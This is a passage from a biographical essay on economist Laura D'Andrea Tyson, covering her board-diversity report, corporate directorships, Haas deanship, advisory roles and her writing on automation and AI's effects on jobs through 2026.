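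She reasoned that there were enough candidates but companies weren't looking for them. A search firm works from its client's description of the job, and if it proposes people who are too far from that description, it loses credibility without changing the client's choice. More names would not help until companies changed the description. A list drawn up without a particular company in mind would also repeat the old fault of starting from "who you know" instead of "what you need". For similar reasons she saw no need for a government database. The Bank of England and others had set up something similar, ProNED, in 1982, and a private search firm eventually absorbed it.

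Stephen Bubb, who led the association of charity chief executives and had written a paper for Tyson's group, disagreed and still wanted a public register. He told Griffiths, in *Tyson opts for a non-execs census* (2003), that a register would help a Midlands manufacturer find someone other than a "mate from the golf club". He had a point about smaller companies. Two thirds of non-executive posts were in companies outside the 350 largest, and those companies are the least likely to pay for a wide search.

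Tyson recommended that a company first work out which skills its board lacked and then search openly for them. She pointed to the "marzipan" layer of managers just below the board, to professional firms, private companies and charities, and to people from abroad. Her argument for charities is a little weaker than it looks. She noted that women led half of the charities in Bubb's association and that the biggest charities were similar in size to large companies, but according to an appendix to her report, women led only a fifth of those biggest charities.

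She was careful about the benefits of diversity. The research she cited found that mixed groups bring more information to a decision, but can also have less trust and higher turnover unless someone works to prevent it. That was one reason she wanted more training and regular evaluation. At the time, only 12 percent of companies in one survey assessed their non-executives' performance. She also called for research on whether diverse boards improve company results, which suggests she did not consider the question settled.

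The recommendation that got the most attention was an annual census of boards. She modeled it on the count of women on the boards of the largest US companies that Catalyst, an American organization, had kept since 1993. By 2003, 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies had at least one woman on their board. Catalyst's president thought the count had helped cause this, though the number of senior women was rising anyway.

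Patricia Hewitt, the trade and industry secretary, said she wanted "real results". In September 2003 her department was still consulting on how to proceed, according to Hansard (2003). The revised code for listed companies, published that July, called for formal and open appointment procedures and yearly board evaluations, but most of those proposals came from Higgs.

Researchers at Cranfield University were already counting women on the boards of the 100 largest companies, and their figures give a rough idea of what counting achieved. Women held 8.6 percent of those seats in 2003 and 12.5 percent in 2010. If about a ninth of the seats open each year (nine years is the usual limit for an independent director), women must have received only 15 or 16 percent of new appointments, so slow turnover was not the main obstacle. In 2011 a review by Lord Davies set a target of 25 percent by 2015, and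 companies reached 26 percent. Counting seems to have had much more effect once it was combined with a target and a deadline, neither of which Tyson had proposed.

### Her own directorships

Tyson joined the boards of Morgan Stanley and Eastman Kodak in 1997, SBC Communications (now AT&T) in 1999, and the property services company CB Richard Ellis (now CBRE) in March 2010. ExpertFile also lists her as a director of the printer maker Lexmark, its parent Apex Swiss Holdings, and Stem, an energy storage company. She advised consulting firms as well.

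Kodak was the least successful of these directorships. She resigned in December 2011 after more than fourteen years on the board, during which digital photography destroyed the company's main business. Kodak filed for bankruptcy the next month. She was one director among many, but her own report lists advising on strategy first among a non-executive's duties.

The more serious criticism concerned Morgan Stanley. In *Inside Job* (2010), his documentary about the financial crisis, Charles Ferguson argued that economists who advised on policy had been too close to the financial industry. He cited Tyson as an example, saying that the bank paid her $350,000 a year and that she had declined to be interviewed. The film contains no evidence that the money changed any advice she gave. Tyson had raised a similar problem in 2003, when she wrote that investors might doubt the independence of a director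 whose fees made up a large part of his or her income, and gave academics as an example. She was concerned about whether such a director could stand up to the company, while Ferguson questioned whether the same person could give the public disinterested advice about banks.

One answer is disclosure, which lets readers discount an opinion but doesn't tell them by how much. Tyson's posts were not secret. *Laura D'Andrea Tyson*, an official White House biography from the Obama years, names several of the investment firms she advised. In 2012 the American Economic Association began requiring authors in its journals to disclose relevant financial ties.

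### Back at Haas

In November 2013 Tyson launched the Institute for Business and Social Impact at Haas, which she directed until 2019. It combined the school's existing programs on nonprofit leadership, responsible business and health management with a competition for social ventures, and added an initiative on women in business, Poets&Quants (2013) reported. There she wrote teaching cases with Jennifer Walske, including one on Sanergy, a company that provides toilets in Kenyan slums. The women's initiative fitted her long-standing interest in the subject, as she also co-wrote the World Economic Forum's annual report on gender gaps.

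She became interim dean in July 2018, while Berkeley looked for a successor to Richard Lyons, and a fall in Black enrolment dominated her term. Only six Black students had enrolled in that autumn's full-time MBA class of 291, down from 19 two years earlier. Ethier reported in *Black Student Numbers Nosedive At Haas* (2018) that Tyson said of the cause, "I really can't explain it," but she did name a shortage of scholarship money as one part of it: "We don't have adequate funding for scholarships, period." The figures give this some support. Of the 27 Black applicants Haas admitted, 22 percent enrolled, against 51 percent of everyone it admitted. At the overall rate, about 14 would have enrolled, which would have made up more than half of the fall since 2016.

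Students and alumni were angry about the delay. Tyson had written that staff had been working on the issue for four months. Olivia Anglade answered that she had warned Lyons in August 2017, and another former student said students and alumni had pressed the school for years. Victoria Williams-Ononye, a Haas student at the time, told Poets&Quants (2018) that the school's strict adherence to Proposition 209, California's ban on racial preferences in public education, had also put off Black applicants.

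Tyson gave two senior administrators 30 days to write a plan. It contained an apology for treating the decline as a statistical anomaly (Ethier, 2018, *Haas ‘Deeply Sorry’ On MBA Diversity, Vows Action*). It also listed nine actions, including more scholarship money, a director of diversity admissions, and credit in admissions for experience with diversity and inclusion. Ann Harrison took over as dean in January 2019, and that autumn 19 Black students enrolled in a class of 283 (Ethier, 2019, *Focus On Diversity Pays Off In Latest Berkeley Haas Class*). That only matched the 2016 number, and the school had changed so many things at once that nobody can say which of them worked. The episode did little visible harm to the school's standing, at least in the Poets&Quants ranking, where Haas rose one place to eighth (Ethier, 2019, *New Dean*).

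### Advising Obama

Tyson never took a full-time job under Obama. She sat on four advisory bodies, none of which could spend money or make rules.

The first was the President's Economic Recovery Advisory Board (2009 to 2011), which Obama created during the financial crisis to bring him ideas from outside the government. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, led it. The policy most associated with the board is the "Volcker rule", which stops banks from trading for their own profit. Volcker campaigned for it, Obama adopted it in January 2010, and Congress passed it that July. The rule forced Morgan Stanley to give up a profitable trading group. Tyson's connection to the bank did not keep the rule from passing, but that is little evidence of what she advised.

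Tyson was more outspoken on stimulus than the administration. Congress had approved $787 billion in February 2009. That July she called it "a bit too small" and said the government should prepare a second package, mainly for infrastructure. Obama's advisers had predicted that unemployment would peak at about 8 percent with the stimulus, but it reached 10 percent in October. This fits her view that the stimulus was too small, but much of the forecasting error came from not knowing how bad the recession already was. She argued for more stimulus again in the New York Times in August 2010. Obama proposed $50 billion for transport the following month, but Congress did not act on it.

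In August 2010 the board also produced a report on tax reform, which set out options and their drawbacks without choosing among them. Obama had ruled out any tax increase on families earning less than $250,000. In a 2012 column, *The Corporate Tax Conundrum*, Tyson argued that the high US corporate tax rate, then 35 percent, pushed investment and jobs abroad and so held down wages at home. That year Obama proposed cutting the rate to 28 percent and making up the revenue by reducing deductions. Taxable profits would have to grow by a quarter to raise the same revenue (35/28 = 1.25), which meant removing deductions that companies would fight to keep. Congress didn't pass the plan, but in 2017 it cut the rate to 21 percent, largely without replacing the revenue. Later studies found that investment rose, as Tyson's argument implied, but that wages rose much less than the law's supporters had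 promised. A lower rate was also in the interest of the companies whose boards she sat on, the kind of overlap Ferguson had complained about.

In 2011 Obama replaced the recovery board with the Council on Jobs and Competitiveness, led by Jeffrey Immelt, the head of General Electric. The council was more practical than the board. It proposed faster permits for construction projects, easier financing for young companies, more engineering graduates and a national infrastructure bank, which would lend public money alongside private investors. Obama ordered agencies to speed up permits for selected projects, and in 2012 Congress made it easier for small companies to raise money. The infrastructure bank was part of a larger jobs bill that failed in the Senate. Richard Trumka, the leader of the main US union federation, dissented from the council's final report, which he thought favored business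 too much. The council last met in January 2012, and Obama let it expire a year later, with unemployment still near 8 percent. The proposals that succeeded were mostly those the president could carry out alone or Republicans also wanted. Large spending on infrastructure, which Tyson cared about most, came only after a law passed under President Biden in 2021.

She was also on the State Department's Foreign Affairs Policy Board from 2011 to 2013, a group of outside experts brought together by Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state. Their advice was confidential, so there is no way to tell what Tyson contributed.

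The last body was the closest to her old research. In late 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology set up a working group on semiconductors, and Tyson joined it. China was planning to put about $150 billion into its chip industry over ten years. The group reported in January 2017 that Chinese subsidies and pressure on foreign companies threatened the American industry, but that the United States would have to innovate faster to keep its lead, because holding China back would not be enough. It recommended joint action with allies against unfair Chinese policies, more research money and skilled workers, corporate tax reform, and ambitious projects to create demand for new kinds of chips. It also advised against automatically opposing every Chinese advance. Several members had run chip companies, so their support for public help to the industry is not surprising.

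Obama left office two weeks later, and the Trump administration relied more on tariffs and export controls. The big public investment came in 2022, when Congress provided about $52 billion for chips, most of it for factory subsidies, which the working group had not emphasized. Tyson had called for a national chip strategy in the Los Angeles Times in July 2021. In April 2022 she and her Berkeley colleague David Teece argued that democracies should coordinate their industrial policies, because the United States could not secure its technology alone. The allies she wanted to work with included Japan, which she had wanted to threaten with retaliation in 1992.

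## Advising California and writing about automation, AI and work

Tyson also advised her own state as a member of the Think Long Committee for California, which the investor Nicolas Berggruen set up in 2010. Other members included Eric Schmidt of Google and two former US secretaries of state, George Shultz and Condoleezza Rice. California relied so heavily on income tax from its richest residents that its revenue plunged whenever the stock market did. In November 2011 the committee proposed lower income tax rates and a sales tax on services, which together would have raised about $10 billion a year. The plan never reached the ballot. In 2012 voters instead approved Governor Jerry Brown's tax increase on high incomes, which made the state even more dependent on the same taxpayers.

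Governor Gavin Newsom created a Council of Economic Advisors on February 21, 2020, with Tyson and Fernando Lozano of Pomona College as co-chairs. It differs greatly from the CEA she had run in Washington, which has its own staff and prepares a yearly report. The California council meets and advises the governor "upon request", according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Gavin Newsom Announces Council of Economic Advisors*, and the state's Department of Finance convenes it. Its members can present research to the officials who write the budget, but they cannot spend money, make rules or require the governor to consult them.

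By May 8, 2026, Renee Bowen, a Georgetown professor of international business, had become the council's chair and Tyson was an ordinary member. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Gavin Newsom welcomes new members to the Governor's Council* (2026) lists AI's effect on the state economy among the subjects of the council's roundtables, but does not attribute any particular decision to the council's advice. By then, Tyson had been writing about AI and jobs for twelve years.

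### From displaced workers to a "good jobless" future

Tyson took up automation in a March 2014 newspaper column, *Intelligent Machines, Displaced Workers*, which also ran in the Gulf Times as *The new machine age needs smart policies*. She was responding to *The Second Machine Age*, a book in which Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee predicted that digital machines would make the economy much richer but spread the gains unevenly. Tyson agreed, writing that computers had already destroyed well-paid factory and clerical jobs and citing an estimate that nearly half of US employment was at risk. But she blamed the slow job growth of the previous decade on weak demand rather than machines.

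The column also raised a more radical possibility, that the labor of many Americans might stop earning a decent living whatever their education. For the near term she wanted a higher minimum wage and a larger tax credit for low-paid workers without children. In the longer term, she thought, governments would have to consider a basic income or a negative income tax. Under a negative income tax, a person who earns E ends up with

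income = G + (1 − t)E

where G is a guaranteed minimum and t is the rate at which the payment shrinks as earnings rise. With a guarantee of $10,000 and a rate of 50 percent, someone who earns nothing has $10,000, someone who earns $8,000 has $14,000, and the payments stop at earnings of $20,000. Working always leaves a person better off. Tyson did not say how high the guarantee should be, which decides most of the cost.

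In a 2017 column, *Labor markets in the age of automation*, published by SHINE, a Shanghai news site, she asked whether the future would be jobless or "good-jobless", with plenty of work but less and less of it paying a middle-class income. She thought it might be some of both. She opposed a tax on robots because it would slow productivity growth, and preferred helping people who lost their jobs, for instance with wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. By that December she was more confident about the number of jobs, and in *Rage against the machine?* Tyson and Lund (2017) called fears of technological unemployment "misplaced".

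Some of the figures in the earlier 2017 column are questionable. Tyson wrote that robots probably eliminated about 400,000 American jobs each year. The study she was describing, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, had estimated a loss of 360,000 to 670,000 jobs in total from 1990 to 2007, which is at most about 40,000 a year. She also reported a consensus that technology explained about 80 percent of the loss of manufacturing jobs, but wrote a few paragraphs later that the effects of technology and globalization were difficult to tell apart.

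At Berkeley, Tyson, John Zysman, the roboticist Ken Goldberg and Olaf Groth, who writes about AI and business, developed the idea of an "era of intelligent tools", which gave a research group its name, Work in an Era of Intelligent Tools and Systems. *Beyond Hope and Despair* (Zysman, Kenney and Tyson 2019) argued that technology alone would not determine what happened to jobs, because companies choose how to use machines, and their choice depends on whether they see workers as assets to develop or costs to cut. Komatsu, a Japanese maker of construction equipment, trains its workers heavily and rotates some of them from the factory through its sales teams. The paper also argued that management fashion affects how companies treat workers. Consulting firms and temp agencies had persuaded American companies that temporary labor was efficient, so companies might also be persuaded to adopt a better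 approach.

The three based their claims on a handful of companies, one of which they knew from a presentation by its own representative, and they called the claims hypotheses. Tyson's 1990 survey with David Levine gives a less hopeful explanation: a company's environment can make it unprofitable to treat workers well, even when doing so would raise output. If that is right, a new story about good management will not change much unless taxes, labor law or competition also change.

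### What Germany did differently

Tyson compared automation in Germany and the United States. As a fellow at the American Academy in Berlin, she lectured on German automation in November 2019, and in 2020 she summarized the research and her recommendations in a report for the Hertie School, a public policy university in the city. *Zukunftsmusik* (2019), her article for the academy's magazine, sets out her argument. Germany had 322 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, three times the European average, yet it had full employment and twice the American share of jobs in manufacturing.

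She compared two studies that used similar methods. In Germany between 1994 and 2014, one more robot per thousand workers eliminated about two manufacturing jobs and added about two in services, so total employment did not change. In the United States between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers eliminated three to six jobs, with no offsetting gain, and lowered wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent. Tyson thought the country's institutions helped explain how German companies behaved. Employees there elect works councils, which employers must consult, and they hold seats on the supervisory boards of large companies.

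The German result was less happy than the totals suggest. Workers already in the factories kept their jobs but accepted slower wage growth, and the share of income paid to workers fell in the regions with the most robots. The lost jobs were mostly ones that young people would otherwise have taken. German training was not an obvious success either. A voucher scheme raised a worker's chance of employment by two percentage points, and low-skilled adults were about 50 points less likely than high-skilled adults to take part in training, compared with a 43-point gap in the United States. Tyson reported all of this and still recommended Germany's "forward-looking vision and leadership" to other countries. She and Zysman disclosed that the German labor ministry helped pay for their joint research.

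### *Automation, AI & Work*

Her fullest statement on the subject is *Automation, AI & Work*, an essay in *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Tyson and Zysman (2022) described AI as "routine-biased technological change on steroids". Routine-biased technological change replaces people in routine tasks, such as bookkeeping, and raises demand for them in non-routine ones, such as managing a team. They argued that AI intensifies this change by making robots more capable and by taking over a growing range of mental tasks, including some that are not routine.

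They borrowed their account of how automation affects employment from Acemoglu and Restrepo. Suppose an insurer employs 60 people on simple claims and 40 on disputed ones, and software starts doing half of the simple work. That removes 30 jobs, which is the displacement effect. Insurance becomes cheaper, the company sells 20 percent more of it, and the 70 remaining jobs grow to 84. This is the productivity effect, a rise in demand for people in tasks that have not been automated. The company also hires 6 people for a new task, checking the software's decisions, which is the reinstatement effect. Employment ends up at 90, though it could exceed 100 if sales grew faster.

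When jobs are lost and created matters as much as how many. Displacement can happen immediately, while the other two effects may take decades and may create jobs in a different city for people with different skills. Tyson and Zysman thought the balance had worsened over the previous thirty years, because displacement had sped up while the gains were smaller than expected. US productivity growth had slowed by nearly half, to 1.5 percent a year, despite the spread of computers.

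They therefore predicted more polarization, in which the share of middle-skill jobs falls while the shares of low-skill and high-skill jobs rise. In the rich countries of the OECD, the middle-skill share of employment fell by about 11 percentage points between the mid-1990s and the late 2010s. They also expected wages to keep lagging behind productivity, which lowers the labor share. If output per worker rises by 30 percent and pay by 10 percent, a labor share of 65 percent falls to 55 percent (65 × 1.10/1.30).

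Tyson and Zysman forecast that there would be enough jobs but too few good ones. They defined a good job as one with middle-class earnings, safe conditions, legal protection, benefits and a chance to build a career. They expected enough jobs because the working-age population was growing slowly, provided governments kept demand strong. Their case for a shortage of good jobs is less secure, because the high-skill share of employment rose by 9 points over the same period and the low-skill share by only 3. Most of the shift was therefore toward better jobs, as they acknowledged. Their case is stronger for individual workers, since a machine operator who loses a job seldom becomes an engineer. They called the forecast a conjecture, and it is hard to prove wrong because they did not say how many good jobs would be too few.

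Work arranged through apps such as Uber was a second threat to job quality. It made up 1 to 3 percent of employment but was growing fast, and it usually came without insurance, training or bargaining rights. One remedy was "portable benefits". If a driver worked 20 hours a week for one company and 10 for another, each company would contribute in proportion to those hours, and the driver would keep the benefits when changing apps.

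Tyson and Zysman used Germany to argue that none of this was inevitable. Germany and the United States both had robots and global competition, but inequality grew far more in the United States, where unions shrank and the minimum wage lost value. Tyson and Zysman attributed Germany's smaller increase to collective bargaining, works councils, training, social insurance and a national minimum wage. The minimum wage cannot explain the earlier record, however, because Germany introduced it only in 2015, after the period covered by the robot study Tyson had relied on. The two countries also differ in many other ways, including Germany's huge export industries, so the comparison shows that outcomes can vary but not which institution made the difference.

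Based on this diagnosis, they proposed lifelong training and help with changing jobs, benefits and legal protection for all workers, and higher incomes for people who stay in low-paid work, through minimum wages, tax credits and "basic income supplements". They also criticized tax systems that make labor expensive and machines cheap. Tyson had rejected a robot tax five years earlier. Removing a tax break for machines is not the same as taxing them, but both would have much the same effect on a company comparing the cost of a robot with the cost of a worker.

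### What AI has overtaken

The essay appeared in the spring of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Tyson and Zysman set aside artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most kinds of mental work, as "not yet a matter of business and policy concerns". They wrote about narrow systems that could not apply what they learned from one problem to another. They said AI could not do most of the work of managers, health professionals, teachers and artists because that work required reasoning, judgment and dealing with people.

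AI systems in 2026 do much of that reasoning. Jason Furman, who chaired the CEA under Obama, said he would now choose them over 20 staff members who had doctorates or were working toward one. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he added that the reaction was generally negative, including among former colleagues. This is one person's opinion, but he knows the work, which is the kind Tyson's staff did in 1993.

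The essay is now weakest where it predicts the future from the past. Tyson and Zysman reasoned that if AI was a stronger form of routine-biased change, its effects would resemble those of the previous thirty years. But a technology that also handles non-routine mental work is no longer biased toward routine, and it need not displace mainly middle-wage jobs. It could reduce the pay of lawyers and programmers without affecting plumbers. Their prediction that jobs would grow in technology and the arts depended on AI's earlier limits, as did their confidence that more education would protect people. Their forecast that there would be enough jobs is also less certain, because the reinstatement effect requires new tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines.

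Benefits that follow the worker and income support for the low-paid still make sense whichever jobs AI replaces. The worry about labor's share of income becomes more serious if machines can replace highly paid professionals as well as clerks. Collective bargaining gives workers a say over new technology, but its force depends on employers needing them, and capable AI may reduce that need. The 2014 column has aged better in this respect than the longer and more careful essay, because it covered the possibility that labor would no longer pay, whatever a person's education.

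### Davos, January 2026

On January 21, 2026, Tyson spoke on a panel about "jobless growth" at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. Brynjolfsson, now at Stanford, moderated and asked whether this time was different. Tyson answered that there is "no such thing in the evidence so far of long-term technological unemployment", according to Digital Watch's transcript, *Preventing Jobless Growth* (2026). She said technology changes what people do and which industries hire them, but the disruption could be "pretty big" and creating new jobs was "a 40-year process".

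Tyson had noted in 2019 that average real wages in England stagnated for forty years during the Industrial Revolution. That is about the length of a career, so the absence of long-term unemployment is little comfort to a person who loses a job at 30. At Davos she wanted governments to keep demand strong and community colleges to work closely with employers, so that students would train for jobs that existed.

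She called her view of how people would share the gains "dystopian". In the digital revolution, she said, middle-income jobs disappeared, real wages fell behind productivity, and "the productivity surplus is going to capital". She specified that she was talking about the past. Nobody on the panel offered figures on whether AI was having the same effect. Economists also attribute the fall in labor's share of income to other causes, such as the growing power of large companies.

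The business leaders had described using AI to augment workers, or help them do more. In what may have been her best contribution, Tyson asked why a company would do that if low-skilled labor made up much of its costs, since "your incentive is to automate it away". Brynjolfsson suggested changing tax incentives and the tests developers use to judge their systems. Ravi Kumar, the head of the IT services company Cognizant, said that companies cut costs when they cannot find growth. Neither explained how to change the incentive for a company whose sales are flat.

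Brynjolfsson presented evidence that complicates her position. Using payroll records, he and his colleagues had found that employment among workers in their early twenties had fallen by about 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software and call centers, and newer data put the fall at about 16 percent. Employment among older workers in the same occupations showed no such decline. Jonas Prising of ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, objected that young people always suffer first when hiring slows. Brynjolfsson replied that employment had grown among young people in the least exposed jobs, such as home health aides, though he stressed that he had found a correlation and had not tested for causation.

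The gap has since widened. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data through June 2026 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. If employment in the less-exposed group had grown from 100 to 105, for example, the exposed group would stand at about 85, so the figure does not mean that one in five lost a job. Fortune (2026) reported that critics have blamed interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and remote work. Those explanations have become harder to sustain as the gap has lasted, and SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

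The same study found no widespread job losses across the economy, which supports Tyson on the number of jobs, at least so far. Her account of who loses fits the findings less well. She and Zysman divided workers by occupation and skill, but the study found a divide between younger and older workers in the same occupation. One of those occupations is software, where Tyson and Zysman had expected growth. They listed customer support among the tasks AI could do, although elsewhere in the essay they expected retailers to need more people for customer service. The closest precedent in her work is the German robot study, in which companies kept their existing workers and hired fewer young ones. Training is a weak answer to this problem if people got much of their training in entry-level jobs.

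Some evidence also seems to conflict with Tyson and Zysman's prediction that AI would help highly skilled workers most and so widen the gap in pay. Brynjolfsson's study of call centers found that AI raised productivity by 14 percent on average, with larger gains for less-skilled workers. Kumar said that productivity had risen by 36 percent for the bottom half of workers and 17 percent for the top half, and that Cognizant had hired more school graduates than ever. With those gains, a worker who handled 10 cases a day would handle 13.6 and one who handled 20 would handle 23.4, reducing the stronger worker's lead from 100 percent to 72 percent.

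Kumar runs a company that sells AI services, so his numbers deserve some caution, but the call-center study also found larger gains for beginners. Both measure output rather than pay, and both compare people within a job, whereas the 2022 forecast was mainly about differences between jobs. Larger gains for beginners also don't guarantee that companies will hire more of them. If junior staff produce 36 percent more, a company can do the same work with 74 of every 100, and it will keep all of them only if it finds 36 percent more work. This returns to Tyson's question about incentives, and may explain how beginners can gain the most from AI while companies hire fewer of them. Brynjolfsson reported growing employment where people used AI to augment their work, but said those people were a minority.

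In July 2026 Brynjolfsson and three other economists organized an open letter, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and the number was approaching 2,000 within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The lab's announcement quotes Michael Spence, with whom Tyson had written about technology and inequality. The announcement and the press reports name only some of the signers, not including Tyson, so they do not show whether she signed.

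The letter's call to steer AI so that it complements people is close to what she asked for at Davos, but its timetable is very different from hers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes the signers' warning of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". If they are right, new jobs, which took forty years to appear after earlier inventions, would have to come much sooner, and so would the training programs Tyson wanted colleges and employers to build.
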